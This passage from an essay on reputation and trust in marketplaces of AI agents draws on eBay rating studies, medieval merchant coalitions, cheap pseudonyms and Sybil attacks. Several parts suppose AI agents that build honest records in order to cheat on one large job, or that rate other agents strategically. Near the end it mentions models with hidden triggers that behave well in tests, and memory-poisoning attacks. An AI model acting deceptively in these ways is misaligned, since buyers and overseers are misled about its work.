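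The premium is small compared with the one in the Bayesian example, where five honest jobs raise a buyer's top price from 7.20 to 11.33. If a dishonest seller's lot were worthless and the established dealer were completely reliable, a premium of 8.1 percent would mean buyers gave a stranger about a 92 percent chance of being honest. Sellers earn less from a track record where buyers already trust newcomers. In an open market of agents without that trust, the premium could be much larger, but many newcomers would find no work.

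Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the 8.1 percent premium was enough to deter cheating. A rough calculation suggests that it could be, but only if one theft destroys the premium. A dealer who kept the money for one $15 lot and sent nothing would be worse off after losing the premium on about twelve later lots, and Swanson typically listed dozens each week.

A second experiment casts some doubt on that. The researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers and gave each seller one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods were not as described. In 35 further matched pairs, sellers with negative ratings sold 40 percent of their lots and sellers without them sold 46 percent, and the researchers found no price penalty. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers' main guess was that buyers saw the overall score on the listing page and did not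 click through to the complaints. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside the score, and an early version of research by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that complaints affected prices only after that change.

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent. This is a much larger penalty than in the postcard experiment, although a seller whose service was getting worse might have lost customers even without the rating.

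Further negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers may have made less effort once they had less of a reputation to protect, or buyers may have become more willing to complain. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) found evidence for the second explanation in negative ratings that eBay buyers had given by mistake and that later disappeared from the record. After such a rating, other buyers were more likely to rate the seller, and their ratings were more likely to be negative.

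Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave eBay. The rise in complaints before sellers left may therefore come partly from failing businesses that ship late and make mistakes, not only from sellers who had decided to cheat their last customers.

### Why ratings are so good

Sellers on eBay received negative ratings only about 1 percent of the time in the early data that Resnick and colleagues cite. The rate is low in large part because unhappy buyers don't leave ratings. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes buyers who have a bad experience and leave the site without rating anyone. Nosko and Tadelis point out in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that a buyer may judge the whole platform by one transaction, so honest sellers lose customers because of a cheat whose own record stays clean.

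Nosko and Tadelis measure a seller's quality by positive ratings as a share of all sales, including unrated ones. Suppose two agents each complete 100 jobs. The first receives 70 positive ratings and one negative, and the second receives 50 positive and one negative. The usual score, the positive share of ratings received, is 98.6 percent for the first agent and 98.0 percent for the second. As a share of all jobs, their positive ratings are 70 and 50 percent.

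They then changed eBay's search results so that some buyers were more likely to see sellers who scored well on this measure. According to Chicago Booth, those buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than a control group. Sellers could not see the measure, so they had no chance to manipulate it. The experiment shows that silence is informative, and that a platform can reward good sellers through its rankings even when buyers cannot tell them apart by their ratings.

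Fear of retaliation also suppressed complaints on eBay, because sellers could rate buyers in return. Saeedi found that the marketplace's overall quality improved after eBay stopped sellers from answering a negative rating with one of their own. But some people withhold criticism even without that threat. Andrey Fradkin and colleagues found that on Airbnb, a fifth of the guests who privately said they would not recommend a host still gave a favourable public rating.

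Ratings can also rise over time without any improvement in the work. Once nearly everyone has a perfect score, a seller can lose business over a rating of four stars out of five. A mildly disappointed customer who does not want to do that much harm gives five, which raises the average and makes the next four-star rating more damaging. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden documented this inflation in a large online labour market, where average ratings rose by more than better work could explain. A score of 4.8 can therefore indicate a good seller in one year and a poor one several years later, so a buyer comparing agents needs to know how each score ranks among current scores.

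Biased ratings can still be informative if buyers allow for the bias. Hui and colleagues modelled buyers who are more likely to leave a rating when they have learned something about the seller, and more reluctant to share bad experiences than good ones. They fitted the model to records of new eBay sellers and to a survey of online shoppers, who thought about 70 percent of new sellers were high quality. In simulations, 25 transactions produced about 17 ratings, which were enough to correctly identify a seller as high or low quality more than 95 percent of the time.

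This result applies to sellers whose quality never changes. In such a model, buyers quickly identify a careless seller, but a calculating one can complete 25 good transactions and cheat on the 26th.

### Spending a record on one large job

At a price of 10 and *d* = 0.9, an agent's future jobs are worth 36 today, or 40 including the present one. Cheating on an ordinary job gains the agent only 5, so it stays honest if buyers are sure to notice a sham.

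Suppose the agent's record attracts a job twenty times as large. The price is 200, honest work costs 120 and a sham costs 20. Honest work earns 80 and preserves future business worth 36, for a total of 116. A sham earns 180. The agent gains 64 by cheating, even if every buyer finds out immediately and nobody hires it again. With these numbers, the agent gains by cheating on any job more than 7.2 times the usual size.

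A calculating agent and a committed one behave the same way on small jobs, so buyers cannot tell from the record which of them is bidding for a large job.

Software agents can build such records quickly. An agent that does a hundred jobs a day completes 25 in six hours, while a human seller on eBay might need months. An operator that has destroyed one good name could therefore build another within a day, if buyers will try new names. The operator would still lose money on low-priced introductory jobs, but could keep those losses small by choosing tiny jobs. A record built quickly may also be less reliable than its length suggests. If buyers usually take two weeks to discover the errors that a sham check missed, a thousand jobs from the past ten days provide very little evidence of honesty.

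A marketplace could respond by weighting each job by the amount at stake. By Bayes' rule, honest work is evidence of a commitment to honesty only to the extent that an agent not committed to honesty would have acted differently. Suppose such agents do honest work 99 percent of the time on trivial jobs, because cheating on them gains almost nothing. Five honest jobs then raise the chance that an agent is committed from 20 percent to just 21 percent, instead of 89 percent. A hundred raise it to only 41 percent.

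A buyer with a job worth 200 would learn more from the largest jobs an agent has done honestly, and how long ago it did them, than from the total value of its past jobs. A hundred jobs at 10 each come to 1,000, but the agent never had more than 5 to gain by cheating on any of them. An operator could still build a record on medium-sized jobs to cheat on a very large one, but each step up to larger jobs would require it to pass up a larger gain from cheating. The operator could also invent large jobs by hiring its own agent under other names, so the marketplace would have to verify that the buyers were independent.

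Stake weighting would make it harder for honest newcomers to win large jobs, since they could no longer qualify by doing many small ones. If the work can be divided, the buyer has a simpler protection, which is to send it in parts and pay for each part only after testing the one before. If a file worth 200 to check is split into twenty parts, the agent can gain only 5 by cheating before the buyer stops. Until the job is almost finished, that is less than the profit the agent expects from the remaining parts.

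## How merchant groups punished cheats, and what agents could copy

A buyer that pays for a large job in parts can punish a cheating agent by ordering no more work. A buyer that will hire an agent only once can't do this, so it depends on other buyers to punish cheating. But whoever reports a cheat, looks up reports or turns down a deal gives something up, mostly for the benefit of others. Medieval merchants who traded over long distances had the same problem, and economists have used their solutions to explain why strangers would punish cheats on one another's behalf.

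### Helping those who have helped others

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone and later receiving help from a third party who knows about it. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a population whose members meet in random pairs and almost never meet the same partner again. In each meeting, one player can help the other, giving up *c* to provide a larger benefit *b*. In the simplest version, players are in good standing if they helped at their last opportunity and in bad standing if they refused. Discriminating players help everyone except those they know to be in bad standing, while defectors help nobody.

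A discriminating player that refuses to help saves *c*. But it then stays in bad standing until its next chance to help, and on average it will need help once before that. If partners know its standing with probability *k*, the refusal costs it *kb*. In a long series of meetings, helping therefore survives only if

*k* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose data-checking agents check one another's files without charging, and each check costs the checker 6 and is worth 12 to the agent that receives it. For cooperation to last, agents must know the standing of more than half their partners, and of a larger share if dealings may end sooner. Nowak and Sigmund's formula requires the average number of rounds to exceed 11 if agents know 60 percent of their partners' standings, 5 if they know 75 percent, and 3 if they know them all. Even then, defectors win if too few agents discriminate at the start.

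As a group grows, its members are usually less likely to know a partner's standing. In simulations where about ten bystanders saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of a population of 20, 47 percent of a population of 50 and 18 percent of a population of 100.

Nowak and Sigmund also found that players who help everyone can undermine cooperation. While everyone cooperates, these players do as well as those who help only players with good reputations, so their numbers can drift upward. Defectors then prosper by exploiting them. An AI agent whose training makes it accommodate every counterpart could weaken a market's ability to deter cheats in the same way.

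Another flaw in this way of scoring conduct is that a player who refuses to help a cheat also loses standing, because the score ignores the reason for refusing. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that theorists moved from this unstable rule to ones that also consider the recipient's standing. Under one such rule, stern judging, refusing to help a player in bad standing counts as good conduct, and helping one counts as bad. A marketplace for agents would repeat the earlier mistake if it lowered an agent's ranking for turning down any job, even one from a known cheat.

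Lin and colleagues compare these models to the seller ratings and mutual reviews that AI agents will meet on commercial platforms. They placed one learning agent in a simulated population that followed such rules. With their training method, the agent learned whom to help and what to report about others, and it earned 99 percent of what full cooperation would have earned. Several standard learning methods instead produced agents that treated everyone alike. Because the successful agent chose its reports as well as its actions to increase its own reward, a similar agent in a real market might learn to rate others strategically as well as to behave well.

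### Punishment with and without records

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proves that cooperation can survive in a community whose members keep changing partners, even when each member knows only its own experience. Such a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if its members carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and it updates those labels systematically.

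Without labels, cooperation relies on contagion. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain, a player who meets a cheat in a prisoner's dilemma defects against every later partner. Those partners do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the player who started it. Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, cite Glenn Ellison's point that one erratic player who never cooperates can destroy cooperation for everybody. A single malfunctioning AI agent could do the same.

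Labels avoid this by directing the punishment at the cheat. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky associate the threat of exclusion with small groups, whose members can accurately observe each other's behavior, and contagion with large groups with less information. A reliable record would let a large group exclude cheats as a small one does, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

Ahn and Suominen studied whether word of mouth could keep sellers honest. In their model, each buyer watches some other purchases and hears from other buyers about the seller it is about to meet. The number of contacts each buyer needs grows roughly with the square root of the market's size, so a buyer in a market 100 times as large needs only about ten times as many contacts.

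The result changes when contacts are costly. If every seller were honest, no buyer would pay for warnings, and sellers would then have no reason to stay honest. Ahn and Suominen showed that some sellers in a large market must supply low quality. In the data-checking market, avoiding a sham saves a buyer 10. If a reliable lookup costs 0.50, buyers will pay for it only when they expect at least 5 percent of unknown agents to deliver shams. If it costs 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. If information costs too much, it is worth buying only when so many sellers are bad that buyers stop trying unknown sellers altogether.

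### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders sent goods across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt might rely on a trader in Sicily to sell a cargo of pepper, and that trader could misreport the price or keep the money. Historians call these representatives agents, though they were people and often merchants themselves. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, used letters and other documents from a synagogue near Cairo to argue that the traders kept their agents honest by forming a "coalition" whose members hired one another and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

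Merchants shared information in business letters. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), a later defence of the theory, reports that about 15 percent of the letters' content discusses other traders' behaviour. Merchants did not need to hear of every offence, as long as they could ask about a representative before hiring them.

Greif argues that merchants punished a cheat who had done them no harm out of self-interest. A cheat whom nobody else will hire has less future income to lose, so he must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose any one buyer of data checking has a 50 percent chance of returning, while an agent in good standing has a 90 percent chance of finding another job with some buyer. If buyers always notice sham checks, an agent in good standing stays honest at a price of 6.56, while one that all other buyers shun needs at least 11. A buyer therefore saves 4.44 by hiring the agent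 in good standing, even if the shunned agent's earlier cheating reveals nothing about its character.

The argument depends on what buyers expect one another to do. If each buyer thinks that others will keep hiring the cheat, the cheat still has plenty of business to lose, so no buyer has a reason to avoid it. Finding a replacement could also cost more than the buyer would save. In Greif's account, merchants in Genoa relied more than the Maghribis did on courts and on each merchant's own relationship with a representative.

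Many Maghribi traders also had property at risk. About 71 percent of those who appear repeatedly in Greif's records acted as both merchants and representatives, compared with 21 percent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. A trader who cheated as a representative could therefore lose money that others owed him as a merchant. One trader in Tunisia complained that after he was accused, people who owed him money conspired to keep it.

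A trader could be punished even if nobody had established his guilt. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement, wrote that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters. He cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network, according to research by Jessica Goldberg that Greif quotes.

### What historians dispute

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account. They argue that the Maghribis used the legal system to enforce agreements with representatives overseas, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates who put informal pressure on one another. But this web did not exclude outsiders or have a clear membership, and in their view it resembled the arrangements of European merchants.

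Greif replied that he had never denied that the Maghribis used courts. He counts only four disputes about representatives in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, in the sources his critics cite. He says the critics mention one of the four cases thirteen times. In another case, the plaintiff had appealed to a court several times without success and threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about the matter. Greif takes this as evidence that public disgrace worked after the court had failed.

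The disagreement is partly about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie understood the accusation against Abūn as a court matter, while Greif argues that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. The documents survive mainly because members of one synagogue deposited them, so counting cases cannot show how often traders went to court. Goldberg (2011) wrote in *Making Reputation Work* that the evidence for reputation was harder to dismiss than Edwards and Ogilvie suggested.

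The letters support the claim that bad news spread and traders lost business because of it. They are much weaker evidence that a closed group could enforce honesty without courts. Even according to Greif, courts made cheating public, helped define it, and settled some disputes over debts and accounts.

### A judge who sells information

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast asked how reputation could work among merchants too numerous to hear about one another by letter. They drew on the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and on the "law merchant", commercial rules that private judges applied. In their model, no two traders meet twice, and only the judge keeps records. Each deal has six steps.

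1. Before dealing, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The traders deal, and each can be honest or cheat.
3. A victim can complain to the judge, at a cost, but only if it asked about its partner beforehand.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay, since the judge has no power to seize anything.
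6. The judge records any unpaid judgment, and later traders who ask will refuse to deal with the cheat.

Each step benefits the party that takes it. Traders buy information because those who don't cannot complain if they are cheated, so a partner has no reason to be honest with them. Victims complain because the damages exceed the cost of complaining, and the cheat pays because future access to the market is worth more than the damages. Traders need to know only whether a partner has failed to pay a judgment, not its full history.

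The damages must be large enough to deter cheating but not so large that the cheat would rather leave. Suppose a data-checking agent charges 10 and its share of the lookup fees is 0.40 a job. At *d* = 0.9, its future access is worth nine times 3.60, or 32.40. A refund of 10 exceeds the 5 that sham work saves, and the agent would rather pay it than lose its access. The buyer will complain if doing so costs less than 10. At *d* = 0.7, access is worth only 8.40, so the agent would abandon its record rather than pay the refund. Buyers who foresee this won't complain, but damages between 5 and 8.40 could still work if complaining costs less than the damages.

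Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can tolerate high costs. In one of their examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, information costs a third of honest profits, a complaint costs three times the profit on a deal, and half of any damages paid is wasted. Traders still do better by being honest at a discount factor of 0.9.

The model assumes that the judge is honest and never makes mistakes. Milgrom and colleagues then consider a judge who threatens to report a false judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. If traders expect one payment to lead to endless further demands, they refuse, and the judge only loses a fee. But this protection fails when cheating is very profitable, because a trader can pay the bribe, cheat once and leave. In the high-cost example above, the most that cheating can pay before honesty breaks down falls from seven times as much as honesty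 to 6.33 times. They thought it would be even harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real judgment. A company that sells ratings of AI agents could face the same temptation.

Officials at the real fairs also had powers that the model leaves out. Milgrom and colleagues note that these officials controlled who entered and left, and could jail a merchant caught cheating there. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions, rather than private judges or merchant associations, enforced contracts at the fairs. The model still shows that record-keeping can support honesty without force, but the fairs are poor evidence that it did so in practice.

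### Towns that answered for their members

*History Lessons*, a 2006 article by Greif, describes what he calls the community responsibility system, under which a merchant's whole town was liable for the merchant's debts. If a merchant bought cloth on credit in another town and did not pay, the seller could complain to the local court, which would ask the buyer's town for compensation. If the buyer's town refused, the court could seize the goods of any merchant from that town who was present. The buyer's town usually had good reason to pay and then recover the money from the defaulter, whose home and property were within its reach.

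The seller needed to know only where the buyer came from, not how the buyer had behaved before. Both towns gained from punishing cheats. The local court protected its own merchants' ability to sell on credit, and the buyer's town protected its members' access to a valuable market. Both sides had to know a merchant's true home, so the system became less reliable as towns grew and merchants could more easily lie about where they belonged. Wealthy merchants also disliked paying for the failures of neighbours they could not supervise. England abolished this collective liability for debts between its own towns in 1275.

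Edwards and Ogilvie's conclusion about the Champagne fairs also challenges this account, because it implies that reprisals between merchant communities were not central there.

Lisa Bernstein's study of New York's diamond dealers, *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), describes a modern arrangement closer to the private-judge system. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agree to take disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. The arbitrators keep the outcome private if the loser pays. Otherwise, the club posts the loser's name in its trading hall and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. Dealers who see the notice have a selfish reason to avoid the loser, because someone who has ignored one award may ignore the next.

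The club relied on more than reputation. Many dealers belonged to close religious communities and had relatives in the trade, so a cheat could lose friends and social standing as well as business. State courts could also enforce the arbitrators' awards. Bernstein's study is therefore good evidence that merchants can replace most lawsuits with private judgments and publicity, but weaker evidence that anonymous traders could do the same.

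### Which features suit AI agents

With software, an agent can check a stranger's record before every deal for a fraction of a cent, which removes most of the cost that worried Ahn and Suominen. A central record could also keep the chance of knowing a partner's standing from falling as the market grows, as it did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Registries of agents could hold such records if operators and buyers agree to use them.

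Shared logs could reduce the cost of complaints. If both sides sign a record of the order, the delivery and the payment, a judge can quickly settle whether a file arrived on time. The log does not show whether the agent checked the file, and investigating that may cost more than the 10 at stake.

Marketplaces must also share records with each other. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a small fair competing with Champagne would have attracted merchants who came once to cheat and then went back to Champagne, where they were still welcome. An agent could cheat on a new marketplace and return to a large one with its record there intact. Sharing records would stop this, but the large marketplace might prefer to keep its records to itself, because it gains customers when its rivals have problems with cheats.

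An operator can take the medieval town's role by tracing an offence to a particular agent, changing that agent's instructions and compensating the buyer. Suppose an operator has fifty data-checking agents on a marketplace, each earning 4 a round. If the marketplace suspends them all until the operator refunds a cheated buyer's 10, each round of delay costs the operator 200. An operator with only one agent would lose 4 a round, so a short suspension would not persuade it to pay. The threat works only if the marketplace can verify which agents belong to which operator.

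A developer is less suited to this role. Thousands of unrelated operators may run agents on the same model, and most cannot stop one another from cheating. Boycotting all of them would repeat the unfairness that wealthy medieval merchants complained about, and buyers would lose many honest sellers. Holding a developer responsible makes more sense when the fault lies in the model itself, for example if it gives false reports under many different operators.

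Maghribi merchants owed one another money, and these debts served as a bond. Marketplaces can copy this too, by holding back an agent's recent earnings for a few weeks and using them to compensate buyers. This protects buyers even if the operator doesn't care about future business, but only up to the amount held.

Other supports are harder to reproduce. An agent has no relatives or neighbours to disappoint, and its operator may live far from the people it deals with. A merchant whose home and family connections were tied to a name had much to lose by abandoning it, while an operator may be able to register a new name for its agent. If the operator can earn the same trust under a new name after an introductory loss of 5, it won't pay more than 5 in damages to save the old one. In the data-checking example, damages of 5 are only just enough to deter a sham, even if every victim complains.

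### The cost to outsiders

The reasoning that keeps a cheat out of a coalition also keeps out honest strangers. The Maghribis needed no formal rule against hiring outsiders. Greif argues that they rarely did so because someone who did not expect work from other members had less to lose by cheating. About 2 percent of the representatives in Greif's sample were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims often did other kinds of business together. The Maghribis did not work through Italian Jewish traders either, even though they thought trade with Christian Europe was the most profitable.

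The same could happen among AI agents. If only one buyer will consider an honest newcomer, the newcomer is in the same position as the shunned cheat in the earlier example, and the buyer would have to pay it 11 instead of 6.56 to rely on its honesty. Large operators whose agents mostly deal with one another could therefore shut out smaller operators just by choosing the cheapest reliable partner. They could also abuse a shared blacklist to keep out competitors, and a joint refusal to deal may break competition law.

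A deposit could make up for the future business that an outsider lacks. In the example, an outsider charging 6.56 would have as much reason to be honest as a member if it stood to lose a deposit of 4.44 by cheating. A judge whom outsiders trust would still have to decide when the group may keep the deposit.

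## New names, copies and silent changes to an agent

A group can shut out a cheat only if it recognises the cheat on the next visit. Online, a cheat may be able to drop a bad record easily by starting again under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. Bad reputations then don't last, although good ones keep their value. Gatta and colleagues expect whitewashing to become a more serious problem with AI agents, because operators can automate the creation of new identities.

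### Why honest newcomers pay for cheats

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives, so players stay for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can see every name's full history, but a player can take a new name at any time for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

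If names were permanent, a mild punishment would be enough to deter cheating. Players would cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round. Cheating would raise a player's payoff by 1 now and lower it by 2 in the next round, so nobody who expected to stay for two rounds or more would cheat.

This rule fails when agents can freely take new names. A cheat can return as a newcomer, whom everyone trusts, and cheat again, earning 2 in every round.

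The community could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after anyone cheats. A new name would then not help the cheater, but this threat is as fragile as contagion. A gentler rule would distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, but in a large community that is almost every round. If 1,000 players each cheat by mistake 1 percent of the time, only about one round in 23,000 has no cheating.

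Friedman and Resnick found that a convention they call "paying your dues" still works despite such mistakes. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average. A cheat who comes back as a newcomer will usually meet an established player and lose 2 if that player defects. Established players need to defect against newcomers in only about 58 percent of rounds to make cheating unprofitable. Everyone else cooperates, and players earn about 95 percent of what full cooperation would give them. If players stay for only five rounds on average, their earnings fall to 89 percent, since more of them are newcomers at any time.

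The general formula for this share is 1 − α/(2 − α). Friedman and Resnick proved that when mistakes are rare but the community is large, no other convention does noticeably better. Established players must be far enough ahead of newcomers that they have no reason to cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for established players to take something from newcomers by defecting while the newcomers cooperate. Each such defection reduces the pair's total payoff by 1, but the established player gains. Making newcomers deal with one another for tiny stakes creates the same gap but loses more of the total payoff.

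Newcomers' dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who might ship at once to established buyers but wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear. Among collectors trading Magic cards, the person without a record had to send cards first. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), which designs a network where an identity is just a cryptographic key, still counts distrust of newcomers as an inherent social cost.

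### What a name has to cost

Suppose that buyers in the data-checking market always notice a sham but pay newcomers the same price as everyone else. An agent that cheats gains 5 and buys a new name before its next job. At *d* = 0.9, a fee *F* for the name deters this only if 0.9*F* ≥ 5, so the name must cost at least 5.56. Raising the price of the work makes no difference, because the cheat charges the same price under its new name. The premium that kept sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's model therefore has no effect if names are free and buyers trust newcomers.

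Shapiro's low introductory price works like a fee. A newcomer gives up 5.56 if it must do its first job for 1 when established agents charge 6.56.

The fee has to be higher when buyers miss more shams. If they notice only one in ten, a name lasts for ten shams on average and must cost 55.56. An honest newcomer charging 10 a job expects to earn a total of 40, so it would stay out of the market. The fee also has to be higher when an operator can sell many shams before buyers react. If it can sell 100 in one round, the name must cost 556, even if buyers eventually notice every sham.

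Fees also exclude honest participants who would gain little from the market. An agent that expects to do one job at a price of 10, for a profit of 4, will not pay a fee of 5.56. Friedman and Resnick add that a fee matters less to the rich. If some players value money a hundredth as much as others do, a fee must be at least 100 to offset what they gain by cheating once, but a poorer player who stays for ten rounds earns only about 10.

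Friedman and Resnick prefer to let each person commit to a single pseudonym that cannot be replaced within one "arena", such as a marketplace. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues one pseudonym per person, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. They compare the cryptography to a letter sealed in an envelope with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on the letter and signs the envelope. The intermediary also signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter, which the applicant can show to others. People may still use replaceable pseudonyms, but others will distrust those who do, so honest participants choose permanent ones.

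For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one name per person or firm, because one name per agent would hardly restrict an operator that can copy its agents at will. Even then, if data checking and translation are separate arenas, an operator with a ruined name in one can start afresh in the other. A single arena for everything would prevent that, but it would also let anyone connect all of an operator's business, including work that its clients want to keep private.

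### One operator with many names

An operator can also use several names at once, known as Sybil identities, to praise its own agent or post bad reviews of a competitor. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is hard to prevent without a central authority that checks identities.

Two strangers can prove that they are separate parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two difficult puzzles in a short time. But an operator with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as fifty participants. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the operator can pass as any number of participants by taking it again under each new name. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because if three members are enough to admit a newcomer, an operator that controls three names can admit as many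 more as it likes.

Traupman also mentions the defence of making each new user pass a test that people can solve and programs cannot. Such a test has no use in a market whose legitimate participants are programs.

An operator can use fake customers to build a false record cheaply. Suppose a marketplace takes 4 percent of each sale. An operator that hires its own agent for ten imaginary jobs at 200 each loses only 80, because the rest of the money comes back to it. If the agent then sells one sham check to a real customer for 200, and the sham costs 20 to produce, the operator more than recovers the 80.

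Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no nontrivial symmetric reputation score can rule out such manipulation. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on the participants' names. An operator could create a fake copy of every participant and every rating in the market, and the copy of the most trusted agent would then score as highly as the original.

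Cheng and Friedman also found asymmetric scores that resist Sybil identities, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. An asymmetric score starts from particular participants, which might be sellers the buyer has used or customers whose identity the marketplace has checked. Fake customers can still praise one another, but their praise has little effect on the score unless one of those starting participants trusts them. A buyer who is new to the market has no experience to start from, so it must rely on someone else's list of trusted participants. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, later proposed a system with provable guarantees under very pessimistic assumptions, so the 2005 theorem does not rule out every useful rating system.

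### Which record tells a buyer what

Buyers may learn little from even a permanent, unique name if the agent behind it changes. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes between the trained model, an agent's configuration and each running instance. A configuration combines a model with instructions, tools and often stored memories. Thousands of instances of one configuration may run at once. Agents with different configurations can behave differently even if they use the same model.

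| Record attached to | What it helps to predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | The rest of that instance's work | The instance may end after one job |
| Configuration | The work of every instance that uses it | A change makes the record out of date |
| Operator | How carefully a firm chooses and supervises its agents | The firm's agents may differ in quality |
| Developer | Faults that many agents on a model share | Operators' instructions also affect conduct |

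Copying an agent can make its record more useful. In the earlier example, where 20 percent of agents are committed to honesty, a buyer would pay at most 7.20 for an unknown agent's first job. If other instances of the same configuration have done ten honest jobs, the buyer would pay up to 11.98 for a new instance's first job. Buyers don't have that kind of evidence about human workers, since one accountant's good work is little evidence about a new colleague. However, the instances may all miss the same kind of error, so many successes on similar files are weaker evidence about an unfamiliar file.

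The penalty for a bad record must also fall on the right party. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. People punish Anna whenever either twin behaves badly, which will not change Betty's conduct if she cares only about herself. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, people have to punish both to deter either.

An operator with fifty copies of an agent is like the second pair of twins. If a marketplace suspends one copy and the other 49 can take over its customers, the operator loses no money. A record of cheating therefore has to apply to every agent whose profits go to that operator. The operator then has a reason to keep the work honest, and buyers can still use each configuration's record to help predict its work.

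### The case that reputation cannot apply

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation is the wrong tool for agents built on language models. The paper lists eight preconditions for reputation to work, drawn from research on its use among people, firms and software.

1. The rated party keeps the same identity over time.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
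3. The same parties interact repeatedly.
4. Both the rated party and the community remember what happened.
5. Third parties can observe its conduct or receive reliable reports of it.
6. The rated party experiences a bad reputation as costly.
7. A new identity is expensive.
8. Others see the punishment and learn from it.

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and cannot be easily duplicated. They describe four features of language-model agents that undermine these conditions: replaceable parts, a switchable persona, detachable memory and free copying. The title compares such agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, whose legal responsibility courts have never settled consistently. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents.

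Hu and colleagues' account differs most from the economic one in its sixth precondition, which they support with brain scans of people who feel excluded. In Klein and Leffler's model, it is enough that an owner loses money and can decide how the firm behaves, and nothing has to hurt the firm itself.

An operator can replace an agent's model, rewrite its instructions or change its tools while its name and ratings stay the same. Many proposed identity schemes identify only an address or a digital wallet, so they do not reveal these changes. Hu and colleagues point out that an old rating may then describe a different agent.

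But an operator that secretly switches to a cheaper model is also selling sham work. The same premium deters this, provided buyers stop dealing with the operator as well as the agent. An unannounced update by the developer is harder to deal with, because the operator may not know that anything has changed and the old ratings mislead buyers until enough new results come in.

Firms keep their reputations while their staff changes, and some sell their names. Friedman and Resnick cite models by Tadelis in which such sales make names less informative, because a less skilled firm can buy a good name. The possibility of a sale also gives a departing owner a reason to stay honest. An operator that would gain 5 by cheating on its last job will not cheat if it could otherwise sell its name for more than 5 and cheating would ruin the sale.

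A model's persona can change, and its behavior can change with it. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In other research, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. Some models behave well in tests but change their behavior when they encounter a trigger.

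A buyer needs to know how often an agent does honest work on jobs like the one on offer, not whether its character is stable. A long record can measure this rate even if the agent's conduct varies, as long as the next job resembles the earlier ones. The method fails if a hidden trigger makes the agent cheat, just as it fails with a human seller who is honest on small jobs and waits to cheat on a large one. Software may be harder to catch, because it can behave honestly thousands of times without a slip.

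**Detachable memory.** Using a model does not normally change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been to a virtual jail. The agent may write that it is sorry and has reformed, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the conversation. They consider an outside store of memories a poor substitute because others can edit it. In one experiment they cite, attackers planted false memories with a 98 percent success rate just by sending the agent queries.

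This is a good reason not to rely on an agent to remember its own punishment. The marketplace can keep the record instead, and the operator can change the agent's instructions when business falls. The agent may also respond directly. Arbel and colleagues argue that a competent agent will take account of any setback to its goals that it learns about while working, whether or not it has feelings.

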